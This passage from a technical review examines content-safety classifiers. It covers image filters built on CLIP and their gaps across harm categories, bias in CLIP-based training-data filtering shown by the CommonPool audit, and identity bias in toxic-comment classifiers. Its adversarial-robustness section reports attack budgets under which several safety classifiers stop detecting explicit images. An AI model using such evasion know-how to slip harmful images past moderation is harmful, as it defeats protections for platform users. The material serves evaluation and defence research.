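Three of the five conventional classifiers (Stable Diffusion's filter, the LAION detector and NudeNet) cover little beyond sexual content. They can pass a picture of a beating because they weren't built to flag violence. MultiHeaded has a head for violence but none for self-harm. Researchers often combine Q16 with NudeNet and call an image unsafe if either flags it. This combination scored 66.5 over the categories it covers.

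The dashes are judgements based on documentation and training data, and they can be wrong. Qu and colleagues list sexual content as outside Q16's scope, yet Schramowski and colleagues found that Q16 flagged nudity in ImageNet. A classifier may respond to a harm that wasn't in its training labels, but a developer can't rely on that without testing it.

Qu and colleagues also trained 11 small networks of their own on frozen CLIP embeddings, one per category, using 80% of the UnsafeBench images. On the remaining 20%, these heads together scored 85.9, compared with 71.7 for GPT-4V on the same images. CLIP's embedding evidently contains enough information to reproduce most of the team's labels, so the older heads' gaps come from a lack of suitable training examples rather than from the encoder. The comparison favours the new heads, because their training images came from the same searches as the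 test images and were labelled by the same three annotators.

### Photographs and generated pictures

Classifiers trained on photographs generally did worse on generated pictures. On sexual images, the LAION detector fell from 78.3 to 67.8, NudeNet from 65.0 to 59.6, and Stable Diffusion's filter from 83.3 to 72.7. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated pictures, improved from 69.2 to 81.5.

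The mix of images matters here too, because 69% of the photographs in this category were unsafe, compared with 61% of the generated pictures. That difference could explain at most slightly more than half of the drop for the LAION detector and Stable Diffusion's filter, and probably explains much less. It cannot explain MultiHeaded's gain, because a smaller share of unsafe images tends to lower F1. In other categories the mix changes too much for a fair comparison. For example, Q16 rose from 63.0 to 83.6 on shocking images, but the share of unsafe images also rose, from 27% to 72%.

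Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to distribution shift. The generated pictures had more noise and complexity than the photographs, and the two groups' CLIP embeddings fell in different parts of the embedding space. The team found that misclassified generated pictures often showed nudity or violence in the style of a painting, or combined several small pictures in a grid.

To test this explanation, the team took photographs that the classifiers had flagged correctly and made painted versions and grids of them. They discarded cases where the editing had changed the content, leaving 17 photographs and 153 variants. The LAION detector, NudeNet and Q16 generally flagged fewer variants as the painted style got stronger and the grid got larger.

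This is better evidence than the comparison between collections, because the content stayed the same while the style or layout changed. But the test used only 17 photographs, and the classifiers had got all of them right, so their accuracy could only fall. Whether a painted nude counts as unsafe also depends on policy, as the team acknowledges. They labelled it unsafe, so a classifier designed to allow art would score lower.

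### Small changes to the pixels

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, too small for a person to notice, designed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Qu and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 1% of its range. They perturbed images that the classifier had classified correctly and counted how many it still got right.

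Random noise of this size had almost no effect on the conventional classifiers, which stayed correct at least 99.9% of the time. Under the strongest attack, each of the five was correct on only 0% to 0.3% of images. Under the same attack, LLaVA stayed correct on 71.2% of photographs and 58.7% of generated pictures, and InstructBLIP on 47.2% and 56.5%.

The paper's summary figures look better, at 29% to 51% for the conventional classifiers, because they average the results for three attacks with those for random noise, which is harmless. Qu and colleagues conclude from these averages that classifiers built on CLIP are more robust than NudeNet. The difference appears mainly under a weak, single-step attack and disappears under the strongest one. The figures for LLaVA and InstructBLIP are upper limits, since a better attack could only lower them.

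Croce and colleagues studied whether a different encoder would help. Their main detector had no trained head. It gave each new image the class of the stored image with the highest cosine similarity. The stored images were 500 pornographic ones, 500 neutral ones, and 500 suggestive ones that served as a buffer for uncertain cases. The attacker knew the encoder and had 16 example images of the class to imitate, but didn't know the stored images. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, about 3%.

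With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the detector recognised 91.6% of unaltered pornographic images and 4.2% of perturbed ones. The team then fine-tuned the encoder for two passes through ImageNet, without any labels. For an image x and a perturbation δ, this training minimises

max ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder, φ the new one, and the maximum is over all perturbations up to a set size. The new encoder therefore learns to give a perturbed image nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. With it, the detector recognised 92.2% of unaltered pornographic images and 75.0% of perturbed ones.

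The loss in accuracy depends on the task. In the three-class test, the detector's accuracy on neutral images fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%. Without the buffer class, the share of neutral images wrongly flagged rose from 4.6% to 7.8%. With the new encoder, accuracy on general image recognition fell more, from 71.8% to 62.6% on ImageNet and from 71.6% to 60.2% on average over 13 other datasets.

Croce and colleagues also attacked the LAION detector. On unaltered images, it detected 99.6% of pornographic images and wrongly flagged 1.8% of neutral ones, far better than on UnsafeBench, whose safe images are much harder to classify. Detection fell to 28.2% when the attacker knew only the detector's encoder, and to zero when the attacker also knew its head.

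Combining the LAION detector with the robust one, so that an image was flagged if either flagged it, raised detection under the encoder-only attack to 91.0% but also wrongly flagged 10.4% of unaltered neutral images. Someone cleaning a training set might accept losing those images, but a platform could hardly review one in ten of its users' harmless pictures.

### Why a new head does not solve the problem

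If an attacker can give an unsafe image the same embedding as a safe one, no classifier head can separate the two. Attackers seldom need an exact match, because moving the embedding across the head's decision boundary is enough.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved how far an embedding can move safely. For a linear head with two classes, the verdict cannot change as long as

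‖z′ − z‖ < |s| / ‖w‖

where z′ is the embedding of the perturbed input and s the original score. The right-hand side is the distance from z to the boundary. Take again the head with w = (2, 1, 3) and the message with a score of 1.3. The length of w is √14, or about 3.74, so no shift shorter than 0.35 can change the verdict at a threshold of 0.5. An encoder that turns invisible pixel changes into large shifts can easily exceed such a margin.

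The theorem guarantees safety below this limit but does not prove that a head must fail above it. For instance, adding (0.3, −0.6, 0) to that message's embedding moves it by 0.67 without changing the score. A head could therefore be robust on a sensitive encoder if training found a direction that separates harmful images from harmless ones and that attackers can't move the embedding along.

In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) trained linear heads on perturbed images from two object-recognition datasets, keeping the encoder frozen. With ordinary encoders, the heads classified fewer than 5% of perturbed test images correctly, and using CLIP, which has a much larger training set, did not solve the problem. With adversarially trained encoders, the heads averaged 42% or 46%, depending on the architecture. For ordinary encoders, fine-tuning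 all the weights on perturbed images worked better than any method that left most of them unchanged.

Croce and colleagues got a similar result when they used small neural networks as heads to predict which two images look more alike. On three ordinary CLIP encoders, the heads were about 90% accurate on clean images and 0.0% accurate on perturbed ones. On adversarially trained versions of the same encoders, they were 74% to 84% accurate on perturbed images. These heads were trained only on clean images, so the result doesn't show what training them on perturbed images could achieve.

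Together, these experiments make it very likely that retraining a linear head cannot fix an ordinary encoder's weakness. The evidence is weaker for nonlinear heads, because neither team trained one on perturbed images with the encoder frozen. Neither team tested retrained heads on a safety task.

### PerspectiveVision and guards that follow a written policy

Qu and colleagues' own tool, PerspectiveVision, is a version of LLaVA that they fine-tuned on UnsafeBench. The user lists the categories to block, and the model labels each image either as safe or with the unsafe category it belongs to. In some training examples, the team left an unsafe image's category off the list and relabeled the image "safe", so that the model would learn to flag only the listed categories.

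They compared it with GPT-4V and with two kinds of CLIP head trained on the same images: the 11 small networks and a set of learned prompts like Q16's. These are the F1 scores on the held-out part of UnsafeBench and on the images that had served to train Q16 and MultiHeaded:

| System | UnsafeBench | Q16's images | MultiHeaded's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks on CLIP | 85.9 | 36.5 | 65.4 |
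| Learned prompts on CLIP | 68.7 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| PerspectiveVision | 84.4 | 55.7 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4V | 71.7 | 53.2 | 57.7 |

The small networks did best on images similar to their training images and worst on Q16's images. PerspectiveVision's score dropped less but was also low on Q16's images, perhaps because a morally negative image doesn't necessarily violate a content policy.

PerspectiveVision's reported average on five outside datasets is 83.6, against 83.0 for GPT-4V, but the plain means of the five listed scores are 81.5 and 78.9. The paper describes three of those datasets as containing only unsafe images, so a rule that flags everything would score 100 on them. The averages are therefore weak evidence about false alarms. Under the strongest pixel attack, PerspectiveVision stayed correct on 92.6% of UnsafeBench images and 88.6% of MultiHeaded images.

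Vision-language models cost more to run than a small head. Classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes. At that rate, a million images processed one after another would cost about $20,000 and take five weeks. PerspectiveVision avoids the fee, but its users still have to run a seven-billion-parameter model on every image.

In return, they are more flexible. A fixed head classifies an image the same way whatever the policy, so if one platform allows nudity and another forbids it, the result must be wrong for one of them. A set of heads such as MultiHeaded's can adapt a little, since a platform can ignore the heads it doesn't need, but a new rule requires new labels and more training.

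Newer guards take the policy as input along with the image. *SafeVision* (2025) accepts new categories in its prompt and can skip its explanation to save time. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains a model first to recognize what unsafe images show, then to apply policies. Its guard was more robust to policy changes than earlier fine-tuned models.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this ability directly with 28 policies and a score that gives credit only when a model judges the same image correctly both before and after the policy changes. Many models with reasonable F1 scores did very badly on it, so they were recognising risky content in general and largely ignoring the policy. The paper reports that its own guards, with three and seven billion parameters, balance speed and accuracy better than earlier guards. Even the smaller one is about ten times the size of the image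 encoder in CLIP ViT-L/14.

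## A CLIP filter for training data and the people it leaves out

Stable Diffusion's filter compares a finished picture with stored phrases. Dataset builders use the same measurement much earlier, to choose the captioned images on which such a model trains. They embed an image and its caption with CLIP and keep the pair if

cos(z_image, z_text) ≥ t

where t is the cutoff. The head is again an untrained similarity threshold, but each image's own caption serves as the reference vector, so the builders don't even have to store any concepts.

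The image-caption pairs come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The captions are alt text, which websites supply for screen readers and search engines, and much of it is useless. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, where 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text and 10.9% of those with alt text had something like "blank". The filter is supposed to discard pairs whose caption doesn't describe the image.

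LAION used a cutoff of 0.3 for its first large dataset, LAION-400M, and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. DataComp, an academic benchmark for comparing ways of selecting training data, starts from CommonPool, a pool of 12.8 billion pairs. Its CLIP filter keeps the top-scoring 30%, a cutoff of 0.281 with a small version of CLIP and 0.243 with ViT-L/14. In each case the builders picked the cutoff that performed best on a chosen set of tests.

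Builders call this a quality filter, but the similarity score depends on the encoder as well as the caption. An accurate caption can score low because the text encoder handles its language poorly, or because similar pictures were rare in the image encoder's training data. A sexist caption can score high if similar captions accompanied similar pictures in CLIP's training data. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) illustrates this with hypothetical examples. The filter therefore also selects by subject, language and point of view, even without explicit rules for them.

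### The audit of CommonPool

Hong and colleagues ran the filter, with ViT-L/14, on a version of CommonPool with 12.8 million pairs, which left 3.84 million. They then compared pass rates, meaning the share of a group's pairs that the filter kept. CommonPool doesn't record who appears in it, so they inferred groups from the captions, the images and the websites:

- They searched the captions for identity words such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "woman".
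- They ran Amazon's face-analysis service Rekognition on 100,000 images. It found faces in about 18,000, and the team used its guesses of gender and age for the 11,000 images with exactly one face.
- For a second estimate of gender, and for race, they compared the CLIP embeddings of those faces with photographs of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race.
- They detected the language of 100,000 captions and estimated each website's country from its address and the location of its server.

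Captions with the words "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" failed the filter much more often than captions with other identity words. The contrast is larger because captions with some of those other words passed unusually often. For example, the filter kept 61% of captions with "woman" or "women", compared with 30% of all pairs and 48% of English pairs. Still, earlier researchers found a similar pattern in filters for offensive text, although OpenAI didn't train CLIP to detect such text.

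The filter also favoured some stereotypes. Captions with an Asian or Latino identity word passed more often if they also mentioned women than if they mentioned men, and the reverse held for "European". Captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often if they were about women, and captions with "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often if they were about men.

The effect of gender depended on age. Among faces that Rekognition estimated to be under 20, female faces were more common than male faces and passed the filter more often. Above 20 this reversed, and older women passed substantially less often than older men.

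The largest shift was in language. English made up 35.5% of the captions, and 48% of English captions passed. Since 30% of all pairs passed, this implies that only about 20% of captions in other languages passed and that the English share rose to about 57%. Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the next highest pass rates. Pairs from non-Western web addresses and servers, and from news sites outside the United States and Britain, also passed less often.

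Much of this Western bias probably comes from language, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the differences between Western and non-Western countries shrank, and some non-Western regions had high pass rates.

### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where a group that is already scarce in the raw data also passes the filter less often. By Rekognition's labels, the raw data had 42.1% more male faces than female ones, and the filtered data had 63.9% more. The filter multiplies the ratio of men to women by the ratio of their pass rates:

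(men / women) after = (men / women) before × (men's pass rate / women's pass rate)

1.639 ≈ 1.421 × 1.153

Men's pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher, so the two rates must have been about 28.6% and 24.8%. Women's share of the faces fell from 41.3% to 37.9%, which is the same change as the rise from 42.1% to 63.9% but sounds much smaller.

The second method of guessing gender gave a similar result. The filter kept 847 of 3,070 male faces (27.6%) and 608 of 2,444 female ones (24.9%). With samples of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 5 points.

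More common languages also tended to have higher pass rates, but race did not follow this pattern. White faces made up 66.8% of the raw sample but passed less often than faces labelled Latino or Black, and faces labelled Asian passed least often. Within the Black group, the pass rate was 35% for men and 29% for women.

### What wrong labels do to the result

Suppose a fraction a of the faces labelled female belong to men, and a fraction b of those labelled male belong to women. If mislabelled faces pass as often as other faces of their true group, then

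measured difference = (1 − a − b) × true difference

If 5% of the labels in each group were wrong, a measured difference of 3.8 points would mean a true difference of about 4.2 points, because errors at the same rate in every group shrink a difference and cannot create one.

Labeling errors related to the similarity score can create an apparent gap in pass rates. If Rekognition tended to label blurred faces as female, and blurred pictures also matched their captions poorly, women would seem to pass less often even if the filter treated both groups alike. The second method doesn't rule this out, because it relies on CLIP, the model under audit. The two methods agreed on 95.4% of faces in the half of the sample where the second method was most confident, but the team didn't compare them on the other half.

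Wrong labels distort the results more for small groups. Suppose 5% of faces are Latino and 67% are White, and the method labels 3% of the White faces as Latino. More than a quarter of the faces labeled Latino would then be White. In a check on 160 photographs, the method labeled race correctly 90.6% of the time overall but only 65% of the time for Latina women. The results for race are therefore less reliable than those for gender.

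Even with perfect labels, an auditor could not tell why one group's pictures pass the filter less often, because those pictures may come from websites with worse alt text. Swapping identity words in the captions would test this, but Hong and colleagues left causal tests to future work.

### What the filter let through

DataComp's builders had already removed pairs that their classifiers for toxic and explicit content flagged. To see what was left, Hong and colleagues looked up the remaining pairs' source websites in a database run by the internet company Cloudflare. Of roughly 400,000 pairs, 4,104 came from sites listed for pornography, violence, extremism or similar content. The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of these, or 25%, not far below the 30% it kept overall.

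The team then read the 4,104 captions and judged 211 of them sexually explicit. Only 11 of those (5%) passed the CLIP filter. The filter removed most of the explicit captions that the earlier classifiers had missed, although its builders hadn't designed it for that.

At CommonPool's full size, those 11 captions correspond to about 350,000 captions. The paper's range of 250,000 to 450,000 is too narrow for such a small count. A range of 180,000 to 630,000 is more realistic, and even that ignores how pairs from the same website tend to be alike. The count also covers only English captions and excludes the content of the images.

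Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 points above the next. Their pictures have careful captions, but many are for sale under licence. Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets, also passed unusually often. A filter that keeps pictures with matching captions thus favours people who describe pictures for a living, whether or not they agreed to the use of their work.

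Birhane and colleagues found similar problems in LAION-400M. They searched it for "Desi", a word for South Asian people and culture, and found 34,516 image-caption pairs. In 11,782 of these (34%), the caption or web address contained a word from a short list of sexual terms. LAION had used CLIP to mark unsafe images, but only 164 of the 11,782 carried the mark. The 34% may be too high because the list included "hot", which a plain text search also finds in "photo". Hong and colleagues recount that the researcher David Thiel later identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and that LAION took the dataset down in December 2023.

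### Where the encoder's associations come from

OpenAI had found biased associations in CLIP by the time it released the model. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 10,000 photographs of faces. CLIP had to choose among 14 categories of race and gender, four non-human labels, such as "animal", and three labels related to crime. It gave a non-human label to 4.9% of all the faces and 14.4% of the Black faces. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

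These rates depended heavily on which labels were available, because CLIP had to pick one of them. Adding "child" to the list reduced the share of faces of people aged 10 to 19 that got a non-human or crime label from 29.5% to 14.7%. Mandal (2023) criticises the test for using racial categories based on the US census and for being too ad hoc to extend to other biases.

Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, tested whether CLIP associates professional women with sex. They collected 20 ordinary photographs each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives. For each photograph they computed

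s = average similarity to phrases about sex − average similarity to phrases naming the profession

and then the effect size

d = (mean s for women − mean s for men) / standard deviation of s

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Of nine CLIP models, eight showed a statistically significant effect for business, seven for medicine and three for science. For ViT-L/14, the version used in the CommonPool audit and in Stable Diffusion's filter, d was 1.11 for medicine, 0.68 for business and −0.07 for science.

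Because s is a difference, a high d can mean that CLIP places women closer to the sexual phrases, further from "doctor", or both. Only the first would push harmless pictures of women toward the threshold of a filter for sexual content.

One of the nine models was trained on LAION-400M, and for that model d was significant for all three professions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic tools to find people in the dataset's images, and labelled the apparent gender and race of about 200 million of them. Men made up 42% of these and women 35%, and the rest were unclear or mixed.

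The team then looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Men were 57% more common in these images than in the whole dataset, people who looked Black were 51% more common, and people who looked Middle Eastern were 206% more common. White and East Asian people were each 22% less common.

Girrbach and colleagues say that this confirms the 2021 tests, which it does for men but not for race as a whole. In those tests, CLIP gave crime labels to 24.9% of White faces and 16.4% of Black ones. OpenAI trained that model on a different, unpublished dataset and tested it by forced choice, so the two results needn't agree. The associations in one web dataset may not all appear in every encoder.

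To measure how closely an encoder's gender associations match its training data, Girrbach and colleagues used 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor". For each word, they took captioned images that mentioned it and showed only men or only women, and computed the share showing women. They also measured whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men. A linear fit between the two measures explained 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation between words, depending on the test pictures. For two early versions of Stable Diffusion, it explained 63% and 64%.

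This is the basis for the team's statement that direct co-occurrence in the data predicts 60% to 70% of gender bias. The figure describes differences between words, so the fit would be just as good if the model leaned further toward men by the same amount for every word. It also doesn't mean that balancing the data would remove 60% to 70% of the bias. Finding that out would require training a model on altered data. For race, the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of non-White people.

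### The loop from one encoder to the next

LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to select the data for LAION-400M, and others trained new CLIP models on that dataset. Anyone who selects data with one of those new models creates a feedback loop, in which a biased encoder filters the training data for its successor.

The loop amplifies bias only if the new encoder, trained on fewer pictures of women, scores their image-text pairs even lower than the old one did. Each new filter normally starts again from the raw web, so a second round with the same pass rates would again give 1.64 male faces for each female one.

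The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Researchers have measured biased associations in CLIP directly, and Hong and colleagues have measured unequal pass rates, subject to the reservations about labels. Encoders very likely pick up gender associations from their data, because Girrbach and colleagues' two measures agree closely. However, they studied LAION-400M after CLIP had filtered it, so their figures can't separate the web's bias from the filter's. The claim that the filter makes the next encoder more biased is still an inference.

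The closest evidence comes from Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models and used regression to estimate how much the training data, architecture and size each affected the results. Only the choice of training data had a statistically significant effect. The baseline was CC12M, a dataset whose builders had replaced people's names with "person". The average effect size was higher than this baseline by 0.608 for DFN (a dataset selected by a neural network), 0.360 for DataComp, 0.351 for OpenAI's original data and 0.333 for LAION.

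The models trained on LAION's data are about as biased as OpenAI's originals, which suggests that not every round of filtering adds bias. Only DFN has a markedly higher figure. Part of that may reflect a better encoder, because some of the 26 tests measure harmless associations unrelated to people, such as whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more than insects, and better models had stronger associations of this kind. Associations in an embedding may also have little influence on what a system finally does. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work on language models that found only a weak correlation between the two.

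None of these studies ran a direct test, which would involve training one encoder on filtered data and another on a random sample of the same size, using both to filter the same raw data, and comparing their pass rates for each group.

### What filtering gains and what it costs

The case for CLIP filtering is that it works for its stated purpose. DataComp compared many ways of selecting data, and its best baseline included a CLIP filter. Models trained on the filtered data from LAION and DataComp achieved record results in recognising images without task-specific training. But most of the tests measured object recognition, so losing pictures of older women or captions in Thai would hardly affect the scores.

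Builders also filter data to remove harmful material. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared seven text filters on samples from Common Crawl. They counted how often each filter removed mentions of real people, grouped by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. Two of the filters were lists of offensive words, three were toxicity classifiers, and two were quality filters that kept documents resembling Wikipedia or pages popular on Reddit.

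| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similar to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
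| Similar to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

A group of women lost the most mentions under every word list and classifier, partly because some of these filters target pornography. The words that the Shutterstock list matched most often were sexual, and the occupation most often removed among Western women was pornographic actor. To that extent the filters did what their builders wanted, and a builder who wants to exclude pornography has to accept some of this imbalance.

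The effect on the dataset as a whole was small. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and 21.2% after filtering with the Shutterstock list, which had the largest effect of the five filters. But samples of named people can miss other losses, because most people in web text are not famous enough to appear in the databases that Stranisci and Hardmeier used.

The quality filters removed more men than women but did little to reduce harmful content. The Reddit-based filter removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that the word lists and classifiers had flagged as harmful. The Wikipedia-based filter kept about nine tenths of the flagged sentences.

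These results favour filters that target a particular harm over filters for general quality, at least as a safety measure. The Shutterstock list lowered women's share of mentions by 0.3 percentage points, while the CLIP filter, which didn't target any harm, lowered their share of faces by 3.4 points. The comparison is rough because one figure counts names in text and the other counts faces in images. For image data, Hong and colleagues suggest a targeted filter that drops every pair from a website that Cloudflare lists as unsafe. This would remove about 1% of CommonPool, and nobody would have to download or look at the images.

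## Toxicity classifiers and comments that mention identity groups

A head built on CLIP inherits the encoder's associations between groups and harms. A trained head can also learn these associations from its own labelled examples. Researchers have studied this most closely in classifiers for toxic comments, because people attack some groups online far more often than others.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, described the problem in a classifier from Jigsaw, a part of Google. They had trained it on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, and it gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the team's test sample were toxic, which implies that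 most comments with the word were toxic too:

P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

On this data, a classifier that flagged every comment containing "gay" would have been right more often than wrong.

The team then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen so that comments with each identity term were toxic no more often than other comments of the same length. They measured bias by filling sentence templates with 50 identity terms and adding up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. The total fell from 74.1 to 52.9, whereas adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages raised it slightly, to 77.7. The imbalance therefore caused part of the bias, but more than two thirds of the variation remained. AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

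Dixon and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from unfairness, which depends on how a website uses the scores. If the website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people will find it harder to discuss gay life there. If moderators read the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, harmless comments with the word "gay" will appear sooner than other harmless comments.

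### Civil Comments and its subgroup metrics

Template sentences are much simpler than real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore released 1.8 million comments from online forums, now known as Civil Comments, with toxicity ratings from paid raters. For 450,000 of the comments, raters also marked which identity groups the text referred to. The raters could catch phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which a search for identity words would miss.

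| Group mentioned | Comments | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| Homosexual | 10,997 | 28.4% |
| Heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Transgender | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Male | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Female | 53,429 | 13.7% |

Even comments about men and heterosexual people were toxic more often than average, so part of the difference may come from arguments about identity in general.

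The ordinary AUC for one group's comments can miss a serious bias. If a classifier adds the same amount to every comment that mentions a group, it still ranks the group's toxic comments above its harmless ones. Borkan and colleagues used three AUCs that together reveal the shift:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that all mention the group. A low value means that the classifier can't tell them apart.
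- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. A low value points to false positives.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't. A low value points to missed abuse.

None of the three metrics depends on how common toxic comments are within the group. An earlier metric from the same team, pinned AUC, did depend on this, so it could mislead.

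Borkan and colleagues also defined "average equality gaps", which detect shifts too small to put harmless comments above toxic ones. For harmless comments, the gap is

½ − P(a harmless comment that doesn't mention the group scores above one that does)

It is 0 if neither kind tends to score higher and 0.5 if the comments that mention the group always do.

They applied the metrics to two versions of Jigsaw's public classifier, Perspective. The later version included extra harmless training examples like those in the Wikipedia experiment. These are the results on template sentences:

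| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, later version | Gap for harmless sentences, first version | Gap for harmless sentences, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

In the first version, subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for all three terms, so the classifier could separate toxic from harmless sentences within each group. But a harmless sentence with "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it. The later version mostly corrected this, but a gap of 0.45 means harmless sentences with the word still scored higher than other harmless sentences in 95% of pairs. A filter with a high threshold might now pass them, while a moderation queue sorted by score would still put them ahead of other harmless comments.

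On real comments, the improvement was mostly limited to texts under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the new examples. Even among these short texts, results didn't improve for comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. This again suggests that the training data caused much of the bias. However, all these metrics depend on reliable labels. If raters tend to label harmless comments about a group as toxic, a classifier that reproduces their labels will look unbiased.

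### How a base rate becomes a higher score

Jigsaw trained its Wikipedia classifier as a whole, without a frozen encoder, but a head on frozen embeddings can learn the same association if the embedding shows which group a comment mentions. Suppose that 30% of the comments naming a group are toxic, compared with 10% of the rest. A logistic regression head works with log-odds, so if it absorbs the whole difference, a mention of the group adds

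ln[(0.30 / 0.70) / (0.10 / 0.90)] = ln(3.86) = 1.35

to the score. A harmless comment that would otherwise get a probability of 0.27 has a score of −0.99. The mention raises the score to 0.36 and the probability to 0.59, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 now flags it. The same happens to any harmless comment whose probability would otherwise lie between 0.21 and 0.5. With the Civil Comments figures for "homosexual" and for all comments, the shift would be about 1.5.

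When the rest of a comment leaves its toxicity in doubt, the head predicts more accurately on average if it uses the base rate of toxicity among comments that mention the group. Using it is therefore not a mistake by the standard of the head's training, but people who write harmless comments about the group are more likely to have them flagged as toxic.

The encoder affects how strongly the head relies on the difference in toxicity rates between comments that mention an identity group and those that don't. If the embedding separated toxic comments from harmless ones perfectly, the mention would add no information and its weight could be zero. When an encoder represents hostility poorly, more comments are hard to classify, and using the base rate improves the head's predictions more.

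### Conditional entanglement

The shift in this example is the same for every comment that mentions the group. A classifier may instead treat a mention as nearly neutral in calm comments but as a sign of toxicity in angry ones. This is conditional entanglement between mentioning a group and attacking it. The term isn't standard, and statisticians would call the effect an interaction.

An auditor can test for it with four versions of a comment that differ only in whether they mention the group (A) and whether they are angry (B), for example about a parking fine. None of the four attacks the group. The interaction is

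I = s(A, B) − s(A, not B) − s(not A, B) + s(not A, not B)

where s is the score before the sigmoid. With invented scores:

| | Calm | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| No group mentioned | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| Group mentioned | −2.7 | 0.2 |

The mention raises the calm comment's score by 0.3 and the angry one's by 1.7, so I = 1.4. Only the angry comment that mentions the group passes a threshold of 0.5, with a probability of 0.55. An auditor who swapped group names only in calm comments would have found almost no effect. The result from one set of four comments may reflect an odd choice of words, so the auditor needs many sets and should check that the average I differs clearly from zero.

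The test has to use scores rather than probabilities because the sigmoid turns equal shifts in score into unequal changes in probability. Adding 1.35 to the score raises a probability of 0.05 by about 0.12 and a probability of 0.27 by about 0.32. On the probability scale, this would look like an interaction even though the head adds the same amount for the mention in both comments.

For a linear head, s = w · z + b. The constant b appears twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so it cancels:

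I = w · [z(A, B) − z(A, not B) − z(not A, B) + z(not A, not B)]

If the encoder adds one vector for the mention and another for the anger, the bracket is zero and no linear head can show an interaction. A non-zero result must therefore come from the encoder. The head still affects the size of the result, which would be zero if w were orthogonal to the bracket.

A neural network or random forest can create an interaction from perfectly additive embeddings. Suppose one coordinate rises by 1 for the mention and by 1 for the anger, and a hidden unit computes max(0, coordinate − 1). The unit outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so I = 1. A decision tree can do the same by splitting on the two features in turn. The auditor can compute the bracket directly from the embeddings to find the source of an interaction in such a classifier.

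In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The interaction between bird and background was close to zero: the score for a complete picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, a property they call "logit additivity". Pasted pictures are a favourable case, though, because anger and a group's name can change each other's meaning in a sentence much more than a background changes a bird.

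### Retraining only the head

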